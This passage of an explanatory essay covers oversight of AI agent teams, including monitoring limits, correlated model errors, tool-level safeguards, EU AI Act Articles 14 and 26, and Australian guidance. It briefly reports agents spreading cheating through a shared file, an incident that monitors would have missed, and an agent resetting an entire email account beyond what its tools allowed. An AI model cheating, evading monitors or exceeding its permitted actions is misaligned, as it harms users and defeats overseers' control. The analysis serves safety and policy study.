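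Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that safety will depend on the environment agents share as well as on how each model behaves. On this view, developers should pay as much attention to shared files and message boards as to the models. The spread of cheating through a shared file supports their argument.

Much of the disagreement is about whether software can monitor agents. Davenport would rely on people, and he cites Google DeepMind researchers who expect agents to monitor one another but consider the method an unsolved problem. The evidence is mixed. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments rejected nearly every cheat, but some of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Automatic monitoring works best when someone can define the danger in advance. On a power grid, that may be a voltage above 435 kV, but no such figure exists for a misleading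 business plan or a subtly wrong medical program.

### How AI agents differ from grid devices

Engineers can calculate how a relay will respond to a given voltage and test the relay before they certify it. A relay has very few possible actions, and it will behave the same way next year unless it breaks or someone changes its settings. A language-model agent may respond differently when a user rewords a request, and it can use its tools in ways nobody expected, as when the agent that had no tool for deleting one email reset the whole account.

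A company can also quickly replace the model behind an agent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive the requirement that safeguards always match a model's actual capabilities and autonomy. To meet this requirement, a company would have to repeat its safety tests whenever it changed the model or gave it a new tool.

Unlike relays, AI agents can also persuade one another, and they often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Models picking at random from three wrong answers would have agreed a third of the time. A second model is therefore a less independent check than it seems. Using models from several companies may help, but the AI Village agents did come from several companies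 and still treated the same nonexistent list as real.

Safeguards that control an agent's tools carry over best to agent teams. A block on outside email works the same way whether the agent is confused, has been persuaded by another agent or is copying another's cheating. Safeguards carry over less well when they rely on the agent's judgement, as with a precedence rule in its prompt, a warning it gives when unsure, or its review of a teammate's work. They are still worth having, because no set of blocks can cover every harmful use of a permitted tool, but a deployer should test how often they fail.

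### What the law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on human oversight of AI. Article 14 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

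Gardhouse and colleagues find two main weaknesses in these rules. Providers must build in oversight measures or tell their customers which ones to use, but the Act doesn't clearly require the customers to use them. The Act also relies on people being able to follow what a system is doing as it happens and to stop or reverse it. People may be unable to do either with a fast team of agents. For instance, an agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may not be able to stop safely.

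Many AI agents also fall outside these rules, because the Act classes a system as high-risk only for certain uses, such as hiring or education. Even for those uses, the EU has delayed the duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. A separate code of practice for developers of general-purpose models treats loss of control as a serious risk, but Gardhouse and colleagues say it contains little specific advice on stopping or overseeing agents.

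The guidance by Reid and colleagues is more practical, but it is voluntary and doesn't commit the Australian government to any policy. It distinguishes systems by who can control them. An organisation that owns all the agents can apply most of the safeguards itself. Organisations that share a system have to agree on common rules, as airlines and air traffic authorities do. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to stop every agent.

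The two documents also differ in what an organisation would have to show. Gardhouse and colleagues describe Article 14 as fairly general, and the provisions they quote don't say how many errors a supervisor should catch. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing the errors supervisors catch under a normal workload with those careful reviewers find when they have enough time.
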